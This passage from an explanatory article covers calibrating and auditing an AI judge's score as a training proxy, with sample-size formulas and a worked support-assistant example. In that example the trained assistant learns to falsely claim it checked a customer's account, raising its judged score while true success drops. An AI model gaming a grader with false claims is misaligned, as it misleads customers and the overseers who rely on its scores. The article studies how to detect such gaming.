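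This happens because the arrow runs from correctness to the score, so improving the policy changes how many answers are correct but not the judge's pass rates for correct and wrong answers. Another correction uses those rates directly and recovers the true share of correct answers, (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80. Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern on nearly 10,000 pairs of answers. When they changed the mix of labels in the calibration sample, their method's estimates were off by as much as 0.14, while the correction based on the judge's error rates stayed within 0.01. When the mixes matched, their method was far more precise.

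Neither correction works for every change. If training makes wrong answers more persuasive, the judge will pass more than 20% of them, and a correction that relies on the old error rate will overestimate the new policy's accuracy.

An average residual of zero can also hide errors that cancel, such as overrating answers to hard questions and underrating answers to easy ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands. A small audit can miss a moderate error. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 labels has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 0.06. Detecting an error of 0.02 with the same probability would take nearly 800 labels. If a team is choosing between two policies that differ by 0.02, passing the 100-label audit doesn't rule out an error as large as that difference.

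### Checking the labelled sample

All of this assumes that the labelled answers represent the rest. Suppose users report 5% of an assistant's answers, but half of the answers that experts check are reported ones. If 40% of the reported answers and 90% of the others are correct, then 65% of the labelled sample is correct, compared with 87.5% of all answers. Weighting the two groups by their real shares corrects the estimate, as long as the team knows how the answers entered the sample.

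Meta's *proxymate* software starts with this check. It then compares the proxy with the target for individual cases, for an average or an experiment's result, and across settings such as countries or periods. The last comparison is the closest to auditing a new policy. The remedy depends on the kind of failure. For example, the analyst can subtract a constant bias, but needs to replace a proxy that can't tell good cases from bad ones.

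Unlike Landesberg and Narayan, who calibrate by default, the Meta researchers recommend adjusting a proxy only after it fails a check. They prove that when a proxy is already adequate, one standard adjustment increases the estimate's error because the labels it uses add noise. This is a good reason not to correct every small discrepancy, but a judge's 1-to-10 scores always need some conversion before they can estimate the share of correct answers.

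In six applications at Meta, the software's checks led teams to use a proxy in four, which cover about 7,500 experiments a year, and to reject every candidate proxy in the other two. These numbers don't show how often the resulting decisions were right.

### One judge from start to finish

Suppose the software firm wants to train its support assistant on an AI judge's score. The team first has to define the target precisely, and it settles on whether the answer would solve the customer's problem. The oracle is a support specialist who follows the answer's instructions in a copy of the product. The specialist doesn't see the judge's score, because it might influence the verdict and make the judge look better than it is.

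The team then draws a graph with arrows into both the score and the target. To find the score's causes, it reads answers that the judge rated much higher or lower than the specialist did, and it looks at what the judge can see. The judge sees the question and the answer but not the customer's account, so it can't check the assistant's claims about the account. The list might look like this:

| Cause of the score | Can training change it? | Does it affect the target? | Test |
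|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | Yes | Yes | Put an error into a good answer and see whether the score falls |
| Length | Yes | Perhaps | Lengthen answers and shorten them again, then give customers either version at random |
| Confident tone | Yes | Probably not | Rewrite answers in a confident tone and back to a neutral one |
| Claim to have checked the account | Yes | Only if true | Add a false claim to wrong answers |
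| Difficulty of the question | Only if the assistant can pass questions to a person | Yes | Label every question, including those it passes on |
| Version of the judge | No, but the team can | No | Rescore a fixed set of answers after every update |

The causes that need the most attention are those that training can change but that don't reliably improve the target. Here these are length, tone and claims about the account. Suppose that in the tests, tone has little effect, but a false claim to have checked the account raises the score by 1.2 points. The team could fix this immediately by showing the judge a log of what the assistant looked up. Suppose it decides to run a short trial of the training first.

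The specialists label 400 random answers from the current assistant. In the calibration fitted to these labels, each extra point of score goes with a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of problems solved. The trial raises the average score from 6.8 to 7.6, so the predicted share rises from 62% to 70%. The specialists then label 200 answers from the new version, of which 61% solve the problem. The average residual is −9 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −17 to −1 once the uncertainty in the calibration is included.

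The edits help to explain the shortfall. The share of answers that falsely claim to have checked the account has risen from 5% to 45%. Each false claim adds 1.2 points to an answer's score, so this increase accounts for 0.48 of the 0.8-point rise in the average score. The team now gives the judge the log and repeats the edits to confirm that false claims no longer raise the score. It then collects new labels for the revised judge and restarts training from the old version.

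How often to sample the target depends on how small an error the team needs to detect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an average error of d, with s as the standard deviation of the residuals, it needs about

(2.8 × s / d)²

labels, if the calibration sample is large enough to add little error of its own. For a yes-or-no target, s might be 0.45. Detecting an error of 10 percentage points then takes about 160 labels, and detecting 5 points takes about 635. At fifteen minutes a label, that is 40 hours of work or 159.

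During training, it is better to schedule audits by the amount of optimisation than by elapsed time. If the team can collect 160 labels at a time, it can audit whenever the calibrated score predicts another 10-point improvement. If the whole improvement is false, the residual will be about −10 points, which is just large enough to detect. If training has also made the target worse, the residual will be more negative and easier to detect.

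After the launch, nobody is trying to raise the score, so labeling 40 random answers a week may be enough. A new model, a new version of the judge or a change in the kinds of questions customers ask calls for an immediate full audit. If the firm has the assistant write sixteen answers to each question and sends only the highest-scoring one, the specialists should label the answers it sends, because these come from the top of the score range, where the judge's errors may be different. Complaints can't replace the random sample, since customers don't report mistakes they never notice.

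The firm should also record how each upgrade changes the score, the share of solved problems and, a year later, renewals. After a few dozen upgrades, it can estimate how these effects are related, measuring the proxy and the outcome on separate groups of customers. Until then, it has evidence that the judge's score tracks solved problems, but it is only assuming that solving more of them leads to more renewals.
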